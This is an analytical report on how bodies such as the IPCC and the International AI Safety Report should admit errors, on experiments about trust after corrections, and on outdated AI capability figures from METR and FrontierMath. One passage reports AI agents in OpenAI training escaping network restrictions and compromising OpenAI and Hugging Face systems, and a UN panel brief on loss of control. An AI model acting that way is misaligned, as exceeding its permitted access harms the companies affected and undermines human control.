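> On page 493 of our 2007 report on impacts we wrote that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035. This is false. The glaciers are losing ice, but they cannot disappear by then, and we have no reliable date to give instead. We took the claim from a source that had not been peer reviewed, and we did not resolve a reviewer's question about the paragraph. Part of the same passage also appears in box TS.6 of the Technical Summary. Our conclusion that shrinking glaciers will reduce water supplies this century does not depend on the date. We thank Graham Cogley and his colleagues for exposing the error. We will publish an erratum by 20 February.

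### Common evasions

In their statement, the IPCC's leaders offered reassurance before any admission. Readers need to know which conclusions still hold, but they can't judge that until they know what was wrong. The leaders also expressed regret about procedures, which explained an error they had not admitted. Fear of losing readers' trust probably accounts for much of this vagueness, and experiments have tested whether that fear is justified.

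Naming a bad source explains how an error got in but does not excuse the assessment body, whose job is to judge sources. The IPCC could truthfully have pointed to the WWF report, but its own authors had chosen to cite it. Attacking the critic is worse, because it makes the error harder to admit later, as Pachauri's "voodoo science" remark did.

A general disclaimer is a less obvious way to avoid acknowledging an error. On the day of the release, OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors. The warning was fair, but it didn't identify which results were wrong, and OpenAI rightly still withdrew the three manuscripts. The UN panel's remark that any snapshot needs revision would be an equally poor answer to a complaint about a particular figure.

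Some institutions remove the false statement. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on the social network X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, replied that he marks a problem as open when he himself does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers involved admitted the mistake, but they and their colleagues deleted most of the original posts, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

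Deleting a post stops it from spreading further, but people who have already repeated the claim may never see a correction. If Weil had left his post up with a correction attached, they could have followed their own link to it. He could also have kept the part that was true, since finding forgotten papers in a scattered literature is useful. MIT Sloan's new title for its blog post has the same weakness, because someone who remembers the old title can't tell from the new one that the school has dropped the claim.

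### Who should speak

In its 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council called for guidelines on who may speak for the IPCC and how. It also recommended an executive director, equal in standing to the scientists who lead the Working Groups, to run the Secretariat and speak for the organisation. The Council found that the existing post of Secretary lacked the autonomy and responsibility this required. An executive director could have replied in December 2009 without waiting for part-time leaders in several countries to agree.

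Staff can issue a holding statement, since it contains no scientific judgement. An admission of error should come from whoever is responsible for the text. For the International AI Safety Report, that person is Bengio, who has the final say on wording. The UN panel's members are jointly responsible for their report, so they would do well to authorise one of the two co-chairs in advance to speak for all forty members. Bengio is also one of those co-chairs, so he would have to say each time which report he was correcting. If the disputed sentence is his own, someone else should announce the result of the check.

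A correction can be announced on social media, but the post should not be the only record of it. Roberts announced the mathematics withdrawals on X, as Weil had announced the Erdős claim, but the notices on the three manuscripts will remain if his post disappears.

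## What admitting an error does to trust

Admitting an error can reduce trust a little, because people trust a source less after learning that it was wrong. But when people already know about a mistake, they tend to think better of someone who admits it than of someone who denies it. Researchers have tested this with news outlets, scientists and politicians.

### A news outlet that retracts a story

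The experiment closest to an institution's position tested trust in a broadcaster. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man from Toronto had become an executioner for ISIS, a story it had retracted in real life. Participants then saw a second feed that contained, depending on their group, CBC's retraction, a tweet from an outsider questioning the story's source, both, or neither. Before and after the second feed, they rated on four-point scales how accurate the claim was and how far they trusted CBC to report the news fully, accurately and fairly.

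The changes below are in points on those scales, compared with people who saw neither message.

| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outsider's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then question | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Question, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction worked very well as a correction. Of the people who saw neither message, 63 per cent thought the claim at least somewhat accurate, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw only the retraction. Beliefs improved by 0.91 standard deviations, while trust fell by 0.12. That loss of trust was slight, since researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.

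In News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), a post about the experiment, study co-author Brendan Nyhan said that an outlet that leaves the correction to others is "going to take the hit anyway". The results only partly support this. When the outsider questioned the story and CBC said nothing, trust fell by about half as much as after a retraction, and it fell a further 0.08 points if CBC retracted the story after the outsider's tweet. But the outsider only asked questions, and 53 per cent of the people who saw that tweet alone still believed the story. A critic with proof, like the glaciologists in 2009, would probably have damaged trust more.

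When an outsider also spoke up about the error, it made no measurable difference to trust whether the retraction or the outsider's criticism came first, but people's beliefs were more accurate when the retraction came first. On this evidence, an institution that expects someone to find its mistake should correct it early for the sake of its readers, because it can't count on gaining trust by doing so.

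In Pew Research Center's *Americans See Skepticism of News Media as Healthy* (2020), many Americans say that seeing corrections raises their confidence in news outlets. The experiment suggests otherwise. This may be because survey respondents have in mind an outlet that hides its mistakes, while the experiment's participants could only compare CBC with what they had thought of it a few minutes earlier. An earlier Swedish experiment, which Freitag and colleagues cite, also found no gain in trust from a correction, though the error concerned only the cost of a water park.

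### Scientists who doubt their own findings

Psychologists divide trust in an expert into judgements of expertise, integrity (whether the person follows the rules of the profession) and benevolence (whether they mean well). *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) introduced a questionnaire that measures these judgements by asking people to place the expert between pairs of adjectives such as "honest" and "dishonest". Admitting an error can push the judgements in opposite directions. In a 2016 experiment by Hendriks and colleagues, readers rated a science blogger who admitted an error in a post lower on expertise, but higher on integrity and benevolence, than one who did not admit it.

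That summary comes from Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, who ran two experiments of their own with 702 German speakers. In the first, 337 people read an interview with a fictitious psychologist. He either doubted one of his old studies because of its weak methods or said it had no weaknesses. He also said whether he would adopt reforms such as publishing his data. Voicing doubt slightly raised his ratings for integrity and benevolence, accounting for 3 per cent of the variation in them after allowing for what he said about reform. It had no reliable effect on his rated expertise or on the credibility of his future work. His statements about reform accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in integrity and benevolence and 23 per cent in expertise. Promising many reforms rather than some made no difference.

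This design could not show whether doubt had helped the psychologist or overconfidence had hurt him. For the second experiment Altenmüller and colleagues therefore added an interview in which the researcher did neither. The average ratings from the 288 people in this part, on a scale from 1 to 6, were:

| Rating | Called his findings definite | Expressed no view | Called his findings preliminary |
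|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

The last two columns show no reliable difference between the researcher who voiced doubt and the one who kept quiet. The researcher who insisted that he was right lost about half a point on every rating. The paper's title is accurate, but people overstate the finding when they cite it as proof that candour earns trust.

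The general public may also react differently. In the second experiment, 90 per cent of participants were university students or graduates, and 81 per cent were women. In the first, Altenmüller and colleagues excluded 105 people who had missed or misunderstood what the psychologist said about his study or about reform. That is reasonable in a test of how people react to an admission, but many readers of a real admission will misread it too. Calling a finding preliminary is also much milder than saying it was false.

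### Researchers whose findings have failed

When another team repeats a study and does not get the same result, the original scientist is in a position more like the IPCC's in January 2010, because the problem is already public. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine such a failed replication. According to Retraction Watch's *Having non-replicable data may not hurt your rep, says study* (2015), some thought of a finding of their own that they were particularly proud of, while others judged a colleague. They rated colleagues who admitted being wrong as better scientists than those who did not. The effects were modest, and the smallest was a Cohen's f of 0.14, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.25 medium.

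Scientists who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually forgiving. Fetterman and Sassenberg recruited theirs through social media, according to Science News' *In science, a lack of replication shouldn’t kill your reputation*, and researchers were also arguing about failed replications there. For *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) surveyed a wider group of 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. In their surveys, a scientist's reputation depended more on how the scientist pursued knowledge and responded to the new evidence than on whether the original result was true.

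Fetterman's team later tested the public's reaction more directly in five experiments, summarised in *Common*, a University of Houston press release of January 2026. Across the experiments, 2,420 Americans read an invented news story about a professor whose finding another team had failed to reproduce. Depending on the version, the professor conceded the mistake, stood by the finding or gave no comment. In the three experiments that measured trust, people rated the professor who conceded as the most trustworthy. In the last experiment, the professor who stood by the finding scored lower than one who had not been asked to respond.

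The benefit was limited to the professor, and an admission did not reliably raise trust in psychology, medicine or science as a whole in any of these experiments. In the last one, people who read the admission were slightly less willing to fund science in general than people who read that nobody had asked the professor. That effect was small and did not extend to funding for psychology, so it may be due to chance, but it does not suggest that an individual's honesty increases trust in the institution.

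### Projections that change

An organisation that publishes forecasts will sometimes have to replace a figure that fit the evidence at the time. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, studied this in May and June 2020, when scientists were repeatedly revising their projections of COVID-19 deaths. In five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, they varied who criticised the models and how much uncertainty the messages conveyed.

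Playing down uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but when projections were later reversed, that gain could shrink or trust could even fall. Emphasising uncertainty also eroded trust in some contexts. PsyPost (2020) quotes Kreps advising scientists to say that models are "simplifications of reality and our best estimate". The IPCC did the opposite when it gave its glacier date a "very high" likelihood, which meant it could not revise the date quietly.

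Kreps and Kriner also found that criticism from Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans. People expected Republicans to criticize COVID-19 models in 2020 more than they expected Democrats to, so they may have discounted Republican criticism. The glacier error reached the public partly through scientists who supported the IPCC's work, whom people could not easily dismiss as opponents.

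### Climate scientists after the winter of 2009–2010

In November 2009, a few weeks before the BBC first reported the glacier dispute, a hacker published thousands of emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Critics claimed the emails proved misconduct, and the press called the affair "Climategate". *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared nationally representative surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010 and found significant falls in belief in climate change, perceived risk and trust in scientists. Trust fell mainly among people with conservative politics or a strongly individualistic outlook. An earlier working paper with the same title reported that Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

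Krosnick, a Stanford researcher quoted by Big Think, thought the emails had little effect. He pointed out that 2008 had been a cooler year and that 2009 had seen the fewest storms since 1997, which people with little trust in climate scientists might take as evidence that warming had stopped. Unemployment and the fight over health care had also pushed climate change out of the American news. Comparing two surveys taken more than a year apart cannot separate these causes.

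The glacier error's effect on trust is even harder to isolate. The working paper uses a survey from December 2009 and January 2010, so many, perhaps all, respondents answered before the IPCC issued its statement. A later survey would have included people who had heard about both the error and the emails, often from the same critics. Journalists also linked the two. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* presents the glacier error as the next episode after the emails.

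Maibach, Witte and Wilson, in *Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, asked specifically about trust in the IPCC. Weather presenters who had followed the email story rated their trust in the IPCC at 2.2 on average, compared with 2.7 among those who had not. The gap in trust for climate scientists was slightly smaller, 2.8 compared with 3.2. The emails came from a British university rather than the IPCC, so some of the IPCC's lower score might reflect the glacier error. But presenters who already distrusted the IPCC may have paid more attention to the emails. Political ideology was one predictor of a negative reaction to the story.

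### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to conflict mostly because they compare an admission with different things. Freitag and colleagues compared people who learned of a mistake with people who never did, so their result includes the trust lost because of the mistake itself. Fetterman's participants all knew that the finding had failed, and only the professor's response varied. Both results can be true, since people lose trust when they find out about an error and lose more if it is then denied.

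The measures differ too. CBC's score came from a question about full, accurate and fair reporting, which a retraction calls into doubt by definition. On the questionnaire for experts, honesty also raises the score. According to *‘Follow the science’*, an article on trust in experts during the pandemic, people generally rate scientists' competence above their integrity and benevolence. An admission of error can therefore improve scientists' weakest ratings, though it may lower their rating for competence. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which qualities the audience cares about more.

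The kind of mistake may also matter. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that their psychologist kept his reputation for expertise because he had learned better methods since the old study, while the blogger in the 2016 experiment had corrected a careless slip that could happen again. If they are right, a body that replaces an outdated finding should lose little standing, but one that corrects an avoidable error like the 2035 date should expect to lose more, however well it words the admission.

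Prior views explain some of the rest, though not in a single direction. In the CBC experiment, corrections reduced trust most among people who trusted the media most, while in the climate surveys the losses were mainly among conservatives and individualists. The first group had the most trust to lose over an obscure story, and the second was reacting to an affair that politicians had already taken up. Unrealistic expectations may also play a part. *Political polarization of trust in science* argues that many people wrongly think science proves things for certain and so expect too much of it. When doctors disclose conflicts of interest, for example, patients who assumed there were none may trust them less. Telling readers in advance that a report will contain mistakes might limit the loss of trust, but none of these experiments tested that.

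### From a scientist to an institution

The evidence that candour helps is almost entirely about individuals. In five studies with 2,034 people, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found that those who saw scientists as intellectually humble, meaning aware of the limits of their knowledge, trusted them more. Methner, Bruckmüller and Steffens found that people judged fictitious politicians who accepted criticism to be warmer and more moral than those who rejected it (*Can accepting criticism be an effective impression management strategy for public figures?*, 2020). These are judgements of character, and a statement signed by a committee tells readers little about anyone's character. If Yoshua Bengio admitted an error in the International AI Safety Report, readers might think better of him without thinking better of the report.

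Experiments on trust in whole fields are less encouraging. Altenmüller and colleagues cite one in which explaining psychology's failed replications, or its moves towards openness, did not increase the public's trust in the field. In another, people who learned about proposed reforms trusted psychology less. One suggested explanation is that they were surprised such safeguards were not already standard. An assessment body that announces an errata procedure only after its first embarrassing mistake could get the same reaction, which is another reason to have the procedure ready at launch.

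An intergovernmental body also has a different audience from the experiments, whose participants were paid a small fee to read about an invented professor. A delegate who helped to approve a faulty summary shares the embarrassment, and a minister who relied on it may have to explain a decision. The experiments also come from very few countries, mostly the United States and Germany. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people, shows that trust in scientists varies between countries, so the same admission may be received well in one country and badly in another.

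The experiments also measured reactions within minutes, usually to a single admission. If an AI assessment is corrected several times a year, readers might come to see corrections as routine, or they might conclude that the reports are carelessly prepared. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

The experiments also don't compare a plain admission with a vague one, which was the choice the IPCC's leaders faced. The professor's "no comment" comes closest to a vague admission, but it contained no regret and no reassurance. An assessment body could test this cheaply before it needs the answer, by showing readers in several countries a false sentence from an assessment, followed by either a plain admission or a statement like the IPCC's of January 2010. It could then ask them whether the sentence was true and how far they trusted the body. The answers would show how many readers a vague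 statement leaves believing the error, and how much trust a plain admission loses.

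## Updates between full reports

A year after publication, an AI assessment will probably contain more outdated findings than mistakes. Outdated findings call for an interim update rather than an erratum. The International AI Safety Report issued two interim updates in 2025, called key updates.

### The two key updates

The UK Government published the first update to the International AI Safety Report on 15 October 2025, eight and a half months after the first full edition. It covers new AI capabilities and their implications for particular risks, such as biological weapons and hacking. The second update, published on 25 November, covers technical safeguards and the ways companies and governments manage risk. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, explained in his foreword to the first update that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace".

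The updates are much shorter than the full reports. The first has about twenty pages before its references, while the references in the February 2026 edition begin on page 157. Two lead writers and sixteen others wrote the first update, and the same two leads wrote the second with eleven others. All of them also worked on the 2026 edition. It came out ten weeks after the second update, so work on the two must have overlapped.

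Fewer people checked the updates than the full report. The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback, as it does for a full edition, and the senior advisers are listed too. The writers also thank five others for comments on the first update and three on the second. For the 2026 edition, Bengio names thirty civil society organisations, eighteen companies and about seventy individuals as reviewers. Companies can spot a wrong claim about their own models faster than anyone else, so their absence makes mistakes in an update more likely, although it also removes one source of pressure on the text.

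The first update does not mark any statement from the January 2025 edition as corrected. The introduction to the second presents it as a record of "what has changed" since that edition, which covers new research and policies but does not clearly include corrections. A long report on a disputed subject almost certainly contained some mistakes, so probably nobody thought of the updates as a place to report them.

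No key update appears to have followed the February 2026 edition by early October. This is not necessarily a lapse, because the first update of 2025 came 259 days after the edition it updated, and the same interval would put the next one at about 20 October 2026.

### How fast a figure ages

The 50 per cent time horizon, a common measure of AI progress, is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. In the first update, the UK Government reported that the best systems had gone from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. That is at least a 6.7-fold increase, or a doubling about every 4.4 months. Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the UN panel's preliminary report puts the doubling time for the complexity of AI's tasks at four to seven months.

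If a quantity doubles every T months, a figure that is t months old is too low by a factor of 2^(t/T).

| Age of the figure | Too low by a factor of, if doubling takes 4 months | Too low by a factor of, if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 months | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 10.8 |

The second edition's newest figures were two months old when it came out and ten months old by early October 2026.

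Measurement errors are often small compared with the progress AI systems make between full reports. In March 2026 METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, cut some of its recent values by up to 20 per cent. A figure that should have been 20 per cent lower is 1.25 times the correct one. With time horizons doubling every four months, systems would make up that difference in 4 × log₂(1.25), or about 1.3 months, after which the published figure would be too low.

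Most of the wrong capability figures in an AI assessment are probably wrong because they are out of date, which errata don't fix. The IPCC has this problem to a much smaller degree, because a glacier loses little of its ice while a report is current.

A figure that was too high by a factor of 300, roughly the size of Anthropic's error about the speed of a cyberattack, would take almost three years of such growth to become correct. Readers can't safely apply the formula themselves, because a trend may slow down or speed up. An assessment body can help by printing the measurement date and recent rate of change beside each capability figure.

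Other figures can become outdated without readers noticing. In February 2026 Bengio reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. By July the UN panel was counting over a billion weekly users of conversational AI, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard. The two counts may not cover the same products. The earlier statement is still true, since a billion is "at least 700 million", but most people will read it as an estimate of the present number. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article in an unrelated Kenyan newspaper also called The Standard, gave the February figure without a date.

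A single event can make a statement outdated even if it contains no numbers. In October 2025, the first key update reported "significant weaknesses" in AI systems' ability to carry out a full cyberattack without human guidance. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The update's judgement was fair when it was published, but no formula could have predicted when it would become outdated.

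### Fixed dates

The simplest design is to publish updates on fixed dates. Readers know when to look for them, staff can plan for them, and nobody can accuse the body of choosing a convenient moment. To keep capability figures within a factor of two of the true values, a body has to update them about once per doubling time. If that is four months, a yearly report needs updates after four and eight months. With two months between the cut-off and publication, the figures would still be up to 2.8 times too low just before each update.

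The two key updates came out 41 days apart, near the end of the period between editions, so readers had nothing newer than the January report until mid-October. Publishing one of them in May would have been more useful, even if it had been less polished.

### Updates after an event

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised thematic briefs on developments "as they arise". It released the first, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September 2026. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* recounts that OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July. The brief came roughly two months after that disclosure, which left enough time to use METR's independent investigation, published in August.

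The diplomatic calendar seems to have mattered as well. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said it was publishing an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered in New York. There are small signs of haste. The press release repeats a sentence in a quotation from a panel member, and the web page gives the brief two different titles. Neither slip matters, but the same haste could let a wrong figure through.

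Responding to an event also pushes a body towards one subject and one interpretation of it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accept that detailed study of such incidents is valuable, but ask why the panel chose this one first. They argue that the incident was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight, and that the panel shifted the blame from the company to the model by treating it as a problem of AI agents with their own goals. They also point out that the panel calls words such as "cheat" and "try" shorthand, yet writes elsewhere that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward.

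In the press release, the panel acknowledges the company's part by calling neglected basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", though it considers the agents' goals the graver concern. The panel could answer this difference of judgement with a published reply. The critics' question about selection is harder to answer, because the United Nations explains that the panel may write briefs on issues of concern "as it deems necessary", which does not give a criterion for choosing them.

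A body could adopt and publish in advance a stricter test, under which a development triggers an update if it makes a statement in the current report untrue or seriously incomplete. The Hugging Face breach would have met this test because of the International AI Safety Report's statement on cyberattacks. The test would also reduce the bias towards dramatic events, since slow changes, such as growth in the number of users, can make a statement untrue too.

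### Living reviews

Medicine has the most developed practice of continuous revision. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, used to expect its authors to update each review within two years or explain why they had not. It now decides case by case, based on whether the question still matters and whether new studies are likely to change the answer. For some questions it publishes living systematic reviews, whose authors search for new studies on a set schedule, often monthly, and add relevant ones as they appear. Cochrane's guidance reserves this format for questions that matter to decision-makers, when existing evidence leaves real uncertainty and new studies that could change the conclusion are likely.

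Many questions in an AI assessment would pass these tests, but the format is hard to transfer. A Cochrane review answers a narrow question, such as whether a drug prevents deaths, and its authors can often combine the studies into one number. There is no such number for whether people could lose control of AI systems. Continuous revision also needs permanent staff, and the people who write the AI reports have other jobs.

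Frequent revision can also produce false alarms. When there is no real effect, researchers who test their data once at the usual 5 per cent threshold still have a one in twenty chance of finding one. If they test the accumulating data after each of five equal batches, that chance rises to about 14 per cent. An assessment body that rewrote its conclusions after every new model's test scores would sometimes mistake noise for a large advance. It should therefore decide beforehand how large a change has to be before it revises a conclusion.

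A sensible compromise would be to update only the numbers continually. A secretariat could maintain one web page with a dozen capability figures, each with its date and source, and leave judgements to the full reports and interim updates. It would need to keep every old version of the page so that an official who quoted a figure in March could still find it in June.

### Special reports

Between its main reports, the IPCC publishes special reports on single subjects. These go through the same review and approval as a main report, so they are thorough but slow. In December 2015, governments invited the IPCC to write one on 1.5 °C of warming, and they approved its summary in October 2018. An AI capability that doubled every four months would have grown more than 300-fold over those 34 months.

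The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a faster arrangement for the UN panel. Working groups would publish reports twice a year, plus extra ones on timely topics. Each report would appear first as a preliminary draft and then, after consultation with a wider expert committee, as a final version. The panel would base the summary of its annual report on these reports. The preliminary drafts would make findings available quickly without implying that they had been fully reviewed. The "advance unedited version" of the panel's first brief is close to such a draft.

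### Which text stands

Each new document makes it harder for readers to know which one to trust. By February 2026 the International AI Safety Report consisted of two editions and two updates. The second edition opens with a list of seven developments since the January 2025 report, so readers of the updates cannot tell from it what has changed since November 2025.

The time-horizon figures show how confusing this can be. The October 2025 figure for the best systems was over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year before. According to the February 2026 list, AI agents could "reliably complete" some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes. A reader comparing the two could conclude that AI got much worse over the winter. The likely explanation is that "reliably" means a success rate well above 50 per cent, but readers of the list have to guess this.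 The growth rates differ too, since the first pair of figures implies a doubling at least every 4.4 months and the second at least every 7.6.

Bengio also narrowed the scope of the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping subjects such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The January 2025 edition remains the series' most recent statement on these subjects, so if someone finds a mistake in its section on copyright, the current edition has no passage where it could be corrected.

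The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a better arrangement for its brief. It promises on its web page to post new versions at the same link and list the earlier ones below, so anyone who follows an old reference will reach the current text. But readers have to find the differences between versions themselves. The panel also presents the brief as "building on" its preliminary report, but has made no similar promise for changes the brief implies to that report. An update should name the statements it replaces, and the publishing body should add a note beside each of them in the online copy of the older report.

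### Labelling the changes

It is tempting to bury a correction in an update. Suppose the January 2025 edition had given a time horizon of 18 minutes when the figure in the source was 54. In the first update, the writers could have reported that the horizon had "risen to over two hours" without mentioning the mistake. That would have been true, but anyone who compared the two reports would have calculated a doubling time of 4.4 months instead of 10.4, which would have made progress look more than twice as fast as it was.

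To prevent this, an update should give the old statement, the new one and the kind of change.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The old statement was right at its cut-off | AI systems' ability to attack without human guidance, after the Hugging Face breach |
| Changed judgement | The evidence is much the same, but the authors now weigh it differently | The UN panel rewords its definition of AI after criticism |
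| Corrected mistake | The old statement was wrong at publication | The invented case of 18 minutes for 54 |

Authors will be tempted to label every change "new evidence", because that implies nobody was at fault. The date of the evidence is a simple check on this. If the study that overturned a statement came out before the report's cut-off, the authors overlooked or misjudged it, and the label is wrong.

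A single sentence in a report may need to be labelled as both a corrected mistake and new evidence. In an invented example, the entry would read: "Corrected mistake: the time horizon in our January report was 54 minutes, not 18. New evidence: it is now over two hours." If the method of measurement changes, for instance to require a higher success rate, the update needs a note with the old figure recalculated on the new basis. Otherwise readers will think the underlying facts have changed.

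In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report marked its reissued announcement of the second edition "UPDATE FOR COMPLETENESS". The Office could label changes to the reports just as easily.

The body should also publish a separate erratum as soon as it confirms a mistake, even if an update is due within weeks. People who relied on the wrong sentence may not be interested in the next update's subject, and those who do read it will be looking for new findings rather than corrections.

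## Errors inherited from sources and passed on to other documents

An assessment body can pass on an error from one of its sources, because other people copy its figures into summaries, press releases and policy papers. The IPCC took the false glacier date from earlier publications, and others then took it from the IPCC. To correct such an error fully, a body has to find both the sources of the error and the documents that repeat it.

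AI assessments are especially exposed to errors in their sources because much of what they report about capabilities comes from preprints, web pages that keep changing, and benchmarks whose makers later find faults in them. The second International AI Safety Report was published on 3 February 2026, and within five months people had found faults in three of its sources.

### METR's time horizons

METR estimates each AI model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on a set of software tasks. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

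p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon, the length at which a model succeeds four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a slope of 1 it is a quarter of h, and with a slope of 0.5 only a sixteenth.

On 20 March METR (2026) explained that its fitting procedure had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. The penalty raised the 50 per cent horizons of the strongest models and generally lowered the 80 per cent horizons of all models. METR had corrected this on 3 March, one month after the International AI Safety Report came out, and the correction cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

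Bengio uses both measures in the report. He writes that the best systems succeed half the time on tasks of "just over two hours" and 80 per cent of the time on 25-minute tasks. His chart of progress shows the 80 per cent horizon, so the mistake made its values too low. A secretariat that knew only about the 20 per cent cut and lowered all its METR figures to match would have made the chart less accurate.

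The correction doesn't affect the report's conclusion that AI systems can do ever longer tasks. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. A dated note beside the figures, which should also give the confidence intervals, would be enough. In a METR note of 22 January, twelve days before the report appeared, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors had warned that many people overstated the precision of these measurements.

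A different revision changed the numbers more. On 29 January METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a set of 228. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon had been 2 hours 17 minutes, which fits Bengio's "just over two hours". On the new tasks it was 3 hours 34 minutes, more than half as long again. Nobody had made a mistake, and the new set came out after the report's cut-off, so Bengio's finding is outdated. The new figure is also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

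A search for "two hours" would not find every affected sentence. In a technical supplement to the report's first chapter, Bengio gives the same 50 per cent horizon as 2.5 hours. The 80 per cent horizon appears as 25 minutes, 30 minutes and 20 to 30 minutes.

METR made its correction easy to find. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ends with a dated list of changes that includes the 3 March correction, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the correction among its publications. Yet METR's answer to a common question on the tracking page still gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes. Bengio posted the preprint of the International AI Safety Report on 24 February, a week before the correction, so that version could not mention it.

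Later users of METR's January figures face the same question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an October paper that models how far AI could speed up its own development, takes a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 from the January release. The paper converts this into a growth rate of 1.93 a year. At that rate, the horizon doubles about 7.6 times in 1,000 days. Cutting the last horizon by 20 per cent removes log₂(1.25), or 0.32, of a doubling, which raises the doubling time to about 137 days and lowers the growth rate to about 1.85. The error makes little difference here, since the paper allows for growth rates from 1.57 to 2.36. An organisation that reaches such a result should publish it so that others need not repeat the calculation.

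### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Tiers 1–3 are easier, and Tier 4 is research-level. Epoch AI initially estimated that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error, based on second reviews of a random sample.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the page for its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after human checks. This was a good interim statement, though it gave no date. Epoch AI released the corrected version 32 days later. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that 338 problems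 remain, so the original set had 350, of which 147, or 42 per cent, were faulty.

In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio put OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 25 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark and its smaller o4-mini at roughly 20. He also said that over 60 mathematicians had vetted the problems, which was more reassuring than it should have been. The corrected scores are higher, but the ranking of models is broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. If a third of the problems had rejected every correct answer, GPT-5's 25 per cent of all problems would have been about 37 per cent of the sound ones. This is only a rough estimate of the error, and a correction should use Epoch AI's new scores.

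The faulty problems also affect a forecast that Bengio cites, in which surveyed experts saw an even chance that AI would reach 55 per cent on the undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030. If a third of those problems also rejected correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67 per cent, so the 2030 forecast could not have come true on the original problems. Someone who looked only for the two scores would miss this forecast.

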